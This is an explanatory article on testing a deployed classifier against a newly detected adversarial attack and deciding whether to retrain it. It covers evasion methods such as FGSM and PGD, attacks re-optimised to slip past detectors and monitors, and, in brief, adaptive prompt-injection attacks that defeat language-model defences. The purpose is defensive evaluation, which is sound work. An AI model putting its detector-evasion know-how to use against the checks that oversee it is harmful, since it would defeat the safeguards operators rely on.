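# Checking whether a deployed classifier withstands a newly detected attack, and deciding whether to retrain it

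## What happens after an attack on a deployed classifier is detected

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. Spam filters sort email into wanted and unwanted, malware scanners sort files into harmful and harmless, and image classifiers attach labels such as "stop sign" to photographs. Most classifiers now learn the task from labelled examples. Anyone who wants a malicious file installed or a junk message delivered has a reason to look for inputs that the learned rule misclassifies. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the United States standards agency NIST (2025) dates early work of this kind to 1988 and demonstrations against spam filters to 2004.

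An operator who detects an attack on a deployed classifier has to check whether the model already gives correct answers under that attack, and then decide whether to retrain it. Someone must also decide separately what to do with the model's output on each suspicious input, because even a sound model may receive an input whose output nobody should rely on yet.

### The model in service and the software around it

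The production model is the exact version of the classifier that now serves real inputs, together with its preprocessing (the steps that turn a raw file or image into numbers) and its decision threshold. Many classifiers output a score, and the threshold determines how the system acts on it. For example, if the operator lowers the threshold for blocking malware from 0.8 to 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 1, the system also blocks files that score between those values, although the learned part of the model stays the same.

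A good deal of other software surrounds the model. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) used the platforms of Uber and Google to list its parts: components that validate and prepare data, a repository of model versions and their settings, a serving component that delivers predictions, and monitoring for falling performance. Research set-ups lack several of these parts, so a laboratory result may not hold for the deployed system.

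Errors in the test software can also look like properties of the model. In *Fortify Machine Learning Production Systems*, Ciolino, Kalin and Noever (2021) ran six attacks against five image classifiers, and ResNet50 appeared immune to all six. The attack software had preprocessed images incorrectly, so ResNet50 scored only 0.33% on unaltered images, while the other four classifiers averaged about 70% or more. The attacks therefore had almost no correct answers to change.

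### How altered inputs cause errors, and what a detector does

In an evasion attack the attacker leaves the model alone and modifies an input, after training is over, so that the output changes. The modified input is an adversarial example. One standard recipe for images, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), works out for every pixel whether a lighter or a darker value would increase the model's error, then shifts each pixel a small step in that direction:

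$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its correct label, $\ell$ is the model's error and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. A person may see no difference between $x$ and $x'$. This method requires access to the model's internals, but an attacker without that access can submit variations of an image and observe the model's outputs. NIST reports that recent methods of this kind typically succeed within 1,000 queries.

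Attackers in the field often use crude methods. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images.

A detector is a separate component that flags inputs that may belong to an attack. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) distinguishes it from a robust classifier, which should give an altered input the same label as the original. The detector should only tell whether someone altered the input. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes one such detector, which runs the model on the input image and on a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or some smoothing, then adds up the differences between the two sets of output probabilities. The sum lies between 0 and 2, with ordinary images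 clustering near 0 and adversarial ones near 2. The operator picks a cutoff in between, balancing missed attacks against false alarms.

There are good reasons to doubt that detecting adversarial inputs is easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ could build a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches nearby inputs for one that the detector accepts and copies its label. This search is far too slow for practical use, so the theorem is mainly useful for checking published claims. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied classifiers far better than any that existed. A detector that raises no alarm is therefore weak evidence that no attack is under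 way.

### The basic measures

Four rates do most of the work in what follows.

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when someone applies a stated attack to them.
- The attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that obtain the wrong output the attacker wants.
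- The false-positive rate belongs to the detector: it is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags.

*Feature Squeezing* reports results for a handwritten-digit classifier with 99.43% accuracy on clean images. Of 100 images that the model had classified correctly, FGSM succeeded on 46 and left 54 correct. A version that repeats the FGSM step many times succeeded on 91 and left 9 correct. Any wrong digit counted as success for these two attacks, so the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy under attack add up to 100%. They can add up to less when the attacker wants a particular wrong digit. An attack that pushed each image towards the digit the model ranked least likely succeeded on 48 of 100 images, while the model still classified 40 correctly. The other 12 were misclassified as digits the attacker wasn't targeting.

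Robust accuracy is meaningful only for a specified attack. A test can therefore produce a robustness verdict, the finding that one version of a model does or does not withstand one stated attack. No test can establish robustness as the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define it, in a definition cited in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024), because that definition requires a system to perform equally well in all circumstances.

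Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 uploads a day, of which 100 belong to a newly detected attack and 99,900 are ordinary. Even if the attack succeeds every time, overall accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which may well not be visible on a chart of overall performance. Now add a detector that flags 90 of the 100 attack uploads and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It also flags 999 ordinary uploads, so only about one in twelve of its 1,089 daily flags is genuine. Similarly, any change to the model that lowers accuracy on ordinary uploads by one percentage point causes 999 extra errors a day, about ten times the number of attack uploads.

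### From alarm to record

After an alarm, the team confirms the attack, reconstructs it, tests the production model against it, decides whether to retrain, and records the process. Most of these steps have counterparts in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security.

A detector may raise the alarm, but in its guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft also tells operators to watch for odd outputs, shifts in a classifier's confidence and sudden rises in user reports. The guidance puts containment before investigation because, as Microsoft points out elsewhere, a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Containment at this stage means blocking an account, limiting the rate of requests or tightening a filter for a few hours. CoSAI asks responders to copy the evidence first,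 including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), because an emergency change can destroy the state they need to examine.

Confirmation means checking that the alarm concerns a real attack. Automating this check would save work at 1,089 flags a day, but it risks dismissing real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured this risk on a related task, in which a language model sorted general computer-security alerts and closed those it judged harmless. The model closed 89.3% of the false alarms, but also 10.6% of real attacks of familiar types and 36.1% of real attacks of types that the researchers had kept out of its training. It gave every answer the same confidence, 0.9, so no confidence cutoff could have separated its correct judgements from its wrong ones. Further training with a penalty for closing real attacks worsened the results,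 and in one run the model closed 69.9% of the unfamiliar ones. A newly detected attack is by definition unfamiliar, so an operator who automates this step should at least have people re-examine a sample of the closed alerts.

Next, responders reconstruct the attack. They collect the raw inputs, the times and accounts involved, the model version, and the model's scores, and they work out the method well enough to produce new examples. They should also search older logs for attacks that the detector missed. In the invented example, it misses ten attack uploads a day, and these may differ from the captured ones in exactly the feature that let them evade detection.

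The operator then runs the attack against the production model and compares the result with an acceptance bar, set before the test, that the model must reach to stay in service. CoSAI lists attempts to reproduce the attack among the checks on a finished repair. Running them before any repair as well takes little work compared with an unnecessary retraining, and only such a test can show whether the model needs repair. The operator decides what to do based on the result, and records both the result and the decision, along with the model version and evidence they rest on.

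### Why an alarm does not show that the model failed

A detector responds to signs of manipulation in an input, whether or not the classifier labels that input correctly. In the digit experiment, 54 of the 100 images altered with FGSM still received the correct label, and a detector would have been right to flag every one of them. *Feature Squeezing* calls such inputs failed adversarial examples.

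Two older conventions for scoring detectors obscure this. One tests the detector alone, on successful attacks only. The other, which *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) criticised, plots detections against false alarms and so gives a system no credit when its classifier resists. In deployment, that work argued, an attack succeeds only if it both changes the prediction and evades detection, and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) holds evaluators of such defences to the same condition. Tramèr states it formally. Write $f(x)$ for the system's output and $\bot$ for a rejection. The system is robust on an input $x$ with correct label $y$ if

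$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ within distance } \epsilon \text{ of } x.$$

The first condition rules out the trivial defence of rejecting everything.

This definition is right for measuring a whole system, but it counts both a correct label and a rejection as success, and an operator deciding whether to retrain needs to count them separately. Suppose the production model in the invented example errs on 20 of the 100 attack uploads, and the detector flags 90 of the 100, at the same rate whether or not the model errs. Then 18 of the 20 wrong outputs are flagged and 2 go unnoticed, so the attack success rate is 2% against the system and 20% against the model. If an attacker learns to evade the detector, all 20 wrong outputs go unnoticed.

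The table separates the robustness verdict from the input status. The robustness verdict applies to a version of the model, and the input status is the decision to use, hold or reject the model's output for a single input.

| | Input flagged | Input not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Model withstands the attack** | Keep the model. The flag alone is no reason to retrain. Decide the input's status separately: hold the output until a rule or a reviewer releases it. | Use the output as normal. Continue to check a sample of traffic, because the attack may change. |
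| **Model does not withstand the attack** | Hold or reject the output and send the input to a reviewer. Choose a remedy for the model or the system; the detector only buys time. | Wrong outputs are reaching users. Contain the attack at once, search the logs for earlier cases, correct what can still be corrected, and choose a remedy. |

Nobody can directly observe the cases in the right-hand column as they happen, so operators learn about unflagged attack inputs from user reports, samples of ordinary traffic and searches of old logs. In the top row, a model that meets its threshold may still make errors on some attack inputs, so a good verdict does not settle the status of a flagged input.

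### The possible decisions

If the production model passes the test, the operator can keep it. That is a decision like any other and deserves the same record.

Changing a threshold or adding a filter is usually the fastest remedy, but a filter that works against one attack may do nothing against the next. *Feature Squeezing* placed a filter that turns every pixel black or white in front of an unchanged digit model. The filter raised accuracy under FGSM from 54% to 92% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33%. Against one attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, accuracy stayed at 0%.

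Sometimes the surrounding software needs to be fixed. If two components prepare the same file differently, or a validation step accepts malformed uploads, retraining on new data will not correct the fault.

The best-known way to retrain a classifier against attacks is adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled attack inputs to the training data. NIST counts it among the few defences that have held up, but warns that it is resource-intensive and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The choice of retraining data also matters. In a simulation in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026), three unseen types of attack lowered a web attack detector's F1 score from 0.905 to 0.465. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. On later, mixed traffic, the detector scored 0.695 after retraining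 on the new data alone and 0.811 after retraining on both old and new data.

Rolling back to an earlier version of the classifier helps if a recent update introduced the weakness, but not if the earlier version shares it. Operators can also switch to a different model that is already available. *ReLATE+* (2025) automates this switch for time-series classifiers. After detecting an attack, it avoids retraining by selecting a resilient model from a set that its developers evaluated in advance.

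The operator can also withdraw the service or have people temporarily take over the classifier's work. At 100,000 uploads a day, people can hardly review everything, so in practice withdrawal means refusing or delaying uploads. This disrupts every ordinary user at once, so the operator should establish before an incident who has the authority to order it. In CoSAI's example division of roles, engineers take the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal team is consulted.

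## Testing the production model against the detected attack

All of these decisions depend on how often the detected attack causes the production model to give a wrong output. An earlier illustration assumed that the model errs on 20 of every 100 attack uploads. A real operator wouldn't know this rate before testing, so the example now uses invented test results instead.

### Preparing the test

The team first makes a frozen copy of the production model, including its weights, preprocessing code, decision threshold and software libraries, and runs every test on that copy. The team can quickly check the copy by feeding it a few hundred logged inputs and comparing its scores with those of the live system. The exact version matters because results don't carry over between releases. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the attack success rate against successive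 language models fell from 5.76% to 2.72% and then rose to 8.19% with a minor update. If a detector works alongside the model, the team freezes that too, and logs the model's label and the detector's flag separately for every input.

Next, someone determines the correct label of each captured input without looking at the production model's output. If the labels come from the model, or from a tool built to imitate it, the test partly compares the model with itself. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) documents a similar problem in the public dataset Virus-MNIST, whose malware "families" came from an algorithm that groups files by numerical similarity. Rerunning that algorithm on the raw bytes recovered 77% of the published labels, so a classifier can score well on the dataset largely by imitating the grouping. The paper also reports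 19 programs that appear as both malware and benign software in another dataset.

An analyst can get an independent label for a suspicious file by running it in an isolated environment. Some altered files will not work at all. The team should set these aside, because an attacker gains nothing when a broken file passes as harmless. The team should also set aside inputs whose labels remain in dispute, and report how many there were.

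The attack inputs need matched clean inputs, which resemble them in everything except the attack. *MARS* (2026), an evaluation of a malware-analysis system, paired 300 malicious Windows programs with 297 benign ones, and 298 malicious Linux programs with 300 benign ones, and labelled them all before the system processed any. The benign Windows programs included installers and legitimate software compressed with a packing tool. Malware authors often pack their files too, so without such examples a system could score well by treating every packed file as malicious.

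Testing on clean inputs also reveals whether a model gives the same answer to everything. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested a language model that plans machine maintenance and found that an attack on its sensor data had a success rate of zero. But the model had answered all 300 queries on clean data by ordering an overhaul, which the scoring never counted as harmful, so the zero success rate is not evidence that the model can withstand the attack.

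A few hundred clean inputs can reveal a broken set-up, but measuring a small loss of performance on ordinary traffic takes a much larger sample of that traffic. Even if the model makes no errors on 300 clean uploads, its true error rate could be nearly 1%, and at that rate its daily errors would far outnumber the attack uploads.

Finally, the team writes down the acceptance bar before it sees any results. The bar should state the maximum attack success rate, the required confidence, the number of trials, what counts as a successful attack, and how much effort the attacker may spend on each input. In the running example, the team wants 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 5%. At 100 attack uploads a day, the team would tolerate up to five wrong outputs daily, before subtracting any that the detector catches.

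A team that picks the pass threshold after testing can always find one that the model meets. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares this to early drug approvals, which treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, researchers had to register trials in advance and make them large enough to support their claims.

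A maximum attack success rate set per input can also look stricter than it is. If an attacker succeeds on 4% of attempts and can make 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.96^{50}$, or about 87%. Where a single malicious file does serious damage, the operator may need to set a far lower maximum or limit the number of attempts.

### Three tests of rising difficulty

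The replay test runs the captured attack inputs, unchanged, through the frozen model. It takes little time, and a failure is immediately useful because each wrong output is one that attackers can already obtain. A pass is much weaker evidence, because attackers may have built the inputs against an earlier version of the model or another vendor's product. Such an input often sits just on the wrong side of that model's boundary between categories. Any retraining shifts the boundary a little, so the old input may no longer fool the new version even if the same method, run again, would succeed at once.

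The captured inputs are also a skewed sample, since the detector flagged most of them. A replay test doesn't measure how the model handles attack inputs that the detector missed and nobody has since found in the logs.

Kaur's analysis makes it possible to say how weak a pass is. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial succeeds against a vulnerable model and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against a sound one. If none of $n$ independent trials succeeds, the odds that the model is vulnerable are multiplied by

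$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}.$$

If a procedure succeeds against 90% of vulnerable models and 10% of sound ones, a single failure divides the odds that the model is vulnerable by nine. If it succeeds against 85% of sound ones instead, a single failure divides those odds by only 1.5. Kaur derived this formula for tests of language models, but it applies equally to stale inputs replayed against a classifier. Stale inputs rarely succeed against any new version, so $q_1$ is close to $q_0$ and the ratio is close to 1. The odds therefore barely change even if the model withstands every replayed input.

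For the variant test, the team applies the attackers' method to new files. It might take 300 malicious files that the production model currently blocks and alter each of them the way the attackers altered theirs. This can reveal that the model detects only the captured files, perhaps because someone has since added them to its training data. The model must classify the original files correctly, or the team would attribute to the attack errors that the model makes anyway. At this stage, the team doesn't use the model's output to adjust the alterations.

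The re-optimised attack removes that restriction. The team reruns the method against the frozen copy and lets it adjust each input according to the model's responses. The acceptance bar should specify how much access the method gets. A query-only test gives it only the model's outputs, while a white-box test also gives it the model's internals, including the gradients that methods such as FGSM use. Most outsiders have less than white-box access, but it's still a sensible choice for a team that wants to find weaknesses before an attacker does, because it makes the search more efficient.

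Re-optimisation may involve thousands of attempts on a single file, which makes it easy to miscount trials. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an adaptive attack with many passes as one trial with its own fixed budget. Under that rule, each file counts as one trial, and the attack succeeds if any attempt within the budget yields a wrong output.

### A defence that held until the attack was re-optimised

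In another experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues ran a transferred attack and a re-optimised one against the same adversarially trained model. The model estimates how many operating cycles a simulated jet engine has left, using a 30-cycle window of sensor data. A fixed rule turns the estimate into one of three decisions: maintain now, inspect, or do nothing. This means the model's errors can be counted much as a classifier's can, even though it predicts a number. The attacker aimed to cause a false alarm, meaning an order for immediate maintenance on an engine with more than 60 cycles left.

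The fixed attack added the same precomputed disturbance to every window. Without any defence, it caused false alarms on 70.2% of the windows from healthy engines. Against an adversarially trained model, that rate was 3.7%, but it rose to 48.5% when Arunkumar and colleagues gave the attacker full access to that model and re-optimised the disturbance against it.

Both figures are attack success rates for the same harm, measured on the same model. The 3.7% is for the fixed attack on all healthy windows, and the 48.5% is for the re-optimised attack on 1,000 of them, so the difference doesn't mean the model got worse over time. The study gives no white-box figure for the undefended model, so it can't show how much protection adversarial training still provided against the stronger attacker. The samples also contain less information than their size suggests, because consecutive windows from one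 engine share 29 of their 30 cycles. But even if the 1,000 windows held only as much information as 100 independent ones, the 95% interval around 48.5% would run from about 39% to 58%, well above 3.7%.

A detector in the same study, which flagged windows unusually far from ordinary data, fared no better. It caught every false alarm under the fixed attack, but 50.4% got past it once the attacker took its threshold into account.

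The team's own monitor checks predictions against the physical fact that an engine's remaining life can't increase. It held the re-optimised attack to a 4.6% success rate when the attacker had one attempt against a clean history. The rate rose to 63.8% when the attacker could act at every window and slowly shift the history that the monitor relied on. Results for re-optimised attacks therefore depend on how long the attacker can keep going, which is one reason to include the attacker's budget in the acceptance bar.

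### What a given number of trials can establish

Suppose an attack has a true success rate $p$, and the team runs $n$ independent trials. The probability of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound $u$ is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \le \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

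*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) derives this bound for tests of whether a model leaks secrets, provided the tester chooses $n$ in advance. With 0 successes in 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%, which supports the claim "below 1%". With 0 in 100, it is 3%. Distinguishing between two low rates takes more data. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 458 trials without a success to shift the odds by a factor of ten in favor of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate.

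In the running example, the team replays 300 captured uploads and the model misclassifies 12 of them. The observed error rate is 4%, below the bar of 5%, but if the trials are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 7%. Because the bar is only an upper limit, the team can use a one-sided bound, which is slightly tighter but still about 6.4%. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the model meets the bar. With 300 trials, the team could have claimed a pass only with 8 errors or fewer. If the observed rate stayed at 4%, the team would need more than 1,300 independent trials to bring the bound below 5%.

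The figures above come from exact binomial calculations, which most statistical software provides. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is a poor choice for such small counts. With no successes in 300 trials, it gives an interval from zero to zero, which would mean the attack can never succeed, and 300 trials cannot show that. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the formula for test sets of fewer than a few hundred items.

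The team then re-optimises the attack against the frozen model, starting from 300 unrelated malicious files that the model blocks. The model gives the wrong output for 144 of the 300 (48%, with an interval of about 42% to 54%). The whole interval is far above the bar, so the verdict is that this version does not withstand the attack. The variant test could not change that verdict, but it may still help the team choose a remedy by showing whether the method works on new files without adaptation.

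If attackers adapted in the same way, the model would produce about 48 wrong outputs a day on 100 attack uploads, compared with 4 at the replay rate. A detector that still flagged 90% of those 48 would miss about five. But the test has attacked only the model so far, so the team doesn't know whether the detector would still flag that many.

### Why 300 inputs may amount to ten trials

The interval for the replay test assumed independent trials, but captured inputs are seldom independent. An attacker who finds one file that works will send many slightly altered copies, and public malware collections contain many such copies. *Measuring Duplication* audited a dataset in which all 142 images in one class formed a single group of near-duplicates. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) found that repackaged duplicates made up about 40% of two Android malware datasets, and that removing them lowered one classifier's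 F1 score by as much as a relative 18.5%. A few malware families can also dominate a collection without exact copying. In *EMBER2024* (2025), 12 of 6,787 families account for 34% of the malicious files.

If inputs come in groups of $m$ similar items, a standard approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same two extremes for questions in language-model tests: when results within a group always agree, the whole group counts as a single observation. Suppose the 300 captured uploads are copies of ten templates, with 30 copies each. The table shows what the team could claim if none of them succeeded.

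| Agreement within a template ($\rho$) | Independent trials | 95% upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even slight agreement between results from the same template removes most of the apparent precision. It also matters how many templates produced the 12 successes in the running example. If all 12 are copies of one template, the team has observed that one template in ten can defeat the model, and the exact 95% interval for that proportion runs from under 1% to about 45%.

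*MARS* grouped near-duplicates before the evaluation, using a measure of how much content two files share. It also checked for overlap between the test files and the files its developers had used while building the system. Another option is to keep every item and adjust the analysis. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) generated 600 requests from 60 originals and calculated its uncertainty from 60 groups. Such adjustments become unreliable when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that, with grouped items, only a Bayesian calculation that modelled the groups kept its stated accuracy at every sample size in the comparison. *Cortex* warns that if every group gives the same result, its resampling method produces an interval of zero width, which is not evidence of certainty.

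With only ten templates, it is simplest to report ten trials and look for more campaigns. The team has more control over the variant test and the re-optimised attack because it chooses the starting files for both. If it picks 300 files from different families and sources, the number of independent trials will be much closer to 300.

### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

A failed attack on an input means only that this particular search found no harmful alteration. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a single weak attack can miss one that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and better attacks can only lower the measured figure.

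*TriShieldRAG* (2026) summarises a long series of broken defences. Carlini and Wagner showed that ten proposed detection methods failed once the attacker optimised against the quantity each detector measured. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a single conference had only made the gradients hard to use. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more, and concluded that an evaluation must assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and can change strategy in response.

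Unusable gradients are a common reason a classifier looks more robust than it is. If the gradient that an attack like FGSM follows is zero or meaningless, the attack fails, even though harmful changes may lie close to the original input. This can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers that read marks on ballots and found models so confident in their answers that numerical rounding turned the gradients into zeros. The models looked robust until the researchers changed the formula the attack was maximising.

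*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. Every model but one failed under a long attack that allowed large changes. As a simple check, the researchers replaced the remaining model's gradient with random noise, and the attack did about as well as before. The real gradient evidently gave the attack little useful information, so the attack's failure was poor evidence that the model was robust.

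*Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) lists several other warning signs that are easy to check: a one-step attack does better than one with many steps, an attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with access, or allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful. In *Fluently Lying* (2026), the main sign is that attacks transferred from another model beat white-box attacks. The running example shows the expected order, since replayed inputs succeed 4% of the time and re-optimised ones 48%. If these figures were reversed, the team should suspect a fault in its re-optimised attack before concluding that the model is robust.

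An attack may also stop too early. Tekwani and Parmar (2022), in *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness*, reproduce results for four models under attacks of increasing length. One model's accuracy was 98.5% on unaltered inputs and 91.7% after 100 attack steps, but it fell to 51.5% after 1,000 steps, 16.0% after 10,000 and 7.6% after a million. Two of the other models levelled off at about 20% and 24% by 10,000 steps. A team can't know in advance which pattern its model will follow, so it should keep increasing the number of steps until the attack's success rate stops rising.

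If the deployed system includes a detector, the attack must also be designed to evade it. An attack designed only to fool the classifier will produce inputs that the detector catches easily, which makes the combined system look better than it is. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) included the detector's score in the attacker's objective. Their detector, a second model trained specifically to resist such attacks, still missed about 57% of the adversarial examples on a standard set of small photographs. It missed 95.6% when the attack used a measure of change size that the detector's training had not covered. These percentages count only examples that had already fooled the classifier, so they aren't success rates over all attempts. In the running example, the team should therefore repeat the re-optimised attack against the model and detector together, and count a success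 only when the model errs and the detector raises no flag.

The defence can also cause a mismatch. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examined classifiers with extra "dummy" categories, to which attacked inputs can be assigned without harm. A standard attack stops as soon as the model prefers any category other than the correct one, so it counts a dummy category as a success and doesn't search for a harmful error.

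Evaluations of language-model traffic screening have the same weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low attack success rates on fixed test sets could have rates of up to 50% under adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise warns that fixed or low-budget attackers make robust defences look easier to build than they are.

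### Standard attack suites and their limits

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for such evaluations. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it called for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of methods, and evidence that each attack had run long enough. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, automated part of this advice for image classifiers. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Three follow gradients, and the fourth uses random search, so it can succeed where misleading gradients cause the others to fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool behind the main public ranking of robust image classifiers.

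Fixed settings make results comparable, but they can't adapt to an unusual defence, as the dummy categories show. Scionis and colleagues raise further objections. AutoAttack gives no indication of how close its result comes to the worst case, and a user can't trade accuracy against cost. The ranking also tests each model at only one size of change. Their alternative looks for the smallest change that makes the model err on each input. If $d(x)$ is the smallest such change found for input $x$, then robust accuracy at any size $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs for which $d(x)$ exceeds it:

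$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{I}\,[\,d(x) > \epsilon\,].$$

Here $D$ is the test set, and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One run gives a curve instead of a single figure, and the curves for different models can cross. When Scionis and colleagues varied the size of change beyond the one used in the public ranking, nearly every model's position moved, and 17 models on one image dataset shifted by at least five places. An operator who knows roughly how large the attackers' changes are should test at that size and somewhat above it.

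The same work presents a method for combining attacks under a fixed budget of passes through the model, so that a team can decide how much computation to spend. It compares the method with AutoAttack on 13 defences for image classifiers, using small pixel changes. Under one common measure of the size of those changes, the method matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 defences with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under another, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 defences with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. A malware team can't use such suites as they stand, because a malicious file has to keep working after the attacker alters it, so the team has to build its test around the detected attack.

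The attack software also needs checking. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 public tools and found that only five had received any code changes in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. CleverHans, one of the best known, was among the inactive ones. An inactive tool may still work well, but it may lack recent attacks or malfunction with newer versions of the libraries it depends on. Before trusting a low attack success rate, the team should run the same tool with the same settings against a model known to be vulnerable. The undefended model in the sensor study served this purpose. The fixed attack caused false alarms on 70.2% of its healthy windows, so broken attack software could not explain the 3.7% rate on the adversarially trained model.

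## Deciding whether to retrain in an automated pipeline

In the running example, the re-optimised attack succeeds on 48% of the files, so the production model does not withstand it. Retraining may still be the wrong remedy if a filter or a repair elsewhere in the system would be enough. Some operators automate this decision with a monitor that tracks one number and starts retraining when it crosses a threshold.

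### The Kubeflow experiment

*Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated retraining pipeline built around a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. Kubeflow is open-source software for training and deploying models on a cluster of machines. The pipeline stores the trained model and its accuracy on clean images. A monitor then measures accuracy on incoming images. If it falls more than 5% from the stored figure, the pipeline starts adversarial training.

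The attacker in this experiment is an insider who copies the model from shared storage and uses the copy to alter a labelled set of digits with FGSM. FGSM, as described earlier, moves every pixel in a single step of size $\epsilon$. The defence uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y))\big).$$

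Here $\ell$ is again the model's error, and $\alpha$ is the size of each small step. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. PGD usually finds more damaging images than FGSM within the same limit because the best direction can change from one step to the next.

Adversarial training runs this search inside the training loop. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average error on the worst images PGD can find:

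$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and the condition limits the change to any one pixel. Bouras and colleagues started from the original weights and made 20 passes through the training data, with 20 PGD steps of size 0.01 for each batch of images. The original training took 10 passes and no PGD, so hardening the model needed roughly 40 times as much computation. That is cheap for a digit reader and may not be for a large model.

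In the results below, the attack strength is the size of the FGSM step, and the training budget is the most that PGD could change a pixel during training. The other figures are accuracy percentages.

| Attack strength | Original model, attacked | Training budget | Hardened model, clean images | Hardened model, images built against itself | Hardened model, images built against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
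| 0.15 | 64.36 | 0.10 | 99.37 | 89.66 | 91.77 |
| 0.15 | 64.36 | 0.15 | 99.18 | 92.42 | 94.56 |
| 0.15 | 64.36 | 0.20 | 98.96 | 92.66 | 95.09 |
| 0.20 | 48.36 | 0.15 | 99.22 | 87.36 | 90.98 |
| 0.20 | 48.36 | 0.20 | 98.96 | 88.57 | 92.86 |
| 0.20 | 48.36 | 0.25 | 98.74 | 88.47 | 92.84 |
| 0.25 | 33.43 | 0.20 | 99.00 | 83.01 | 88.15 |
| 0.25 | 33.43 | 0.25 | 98.83 | 83.27 | 89.40 |
| 0.25 | 33.43 | 0.30 | 98.55 | 82.22 | 89.81 |

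Against FGSM at the greatest strength, retraining with a matching budget raised accuracy from 33.43% to 89.40% on the old attack images and to 83.27% on images built against the retrained model. The 83.27% figure matters more here, because an insider who could copy the first model can copy its replacement too. Restricting access to the storage would address the copying directly, which retraining does not do.

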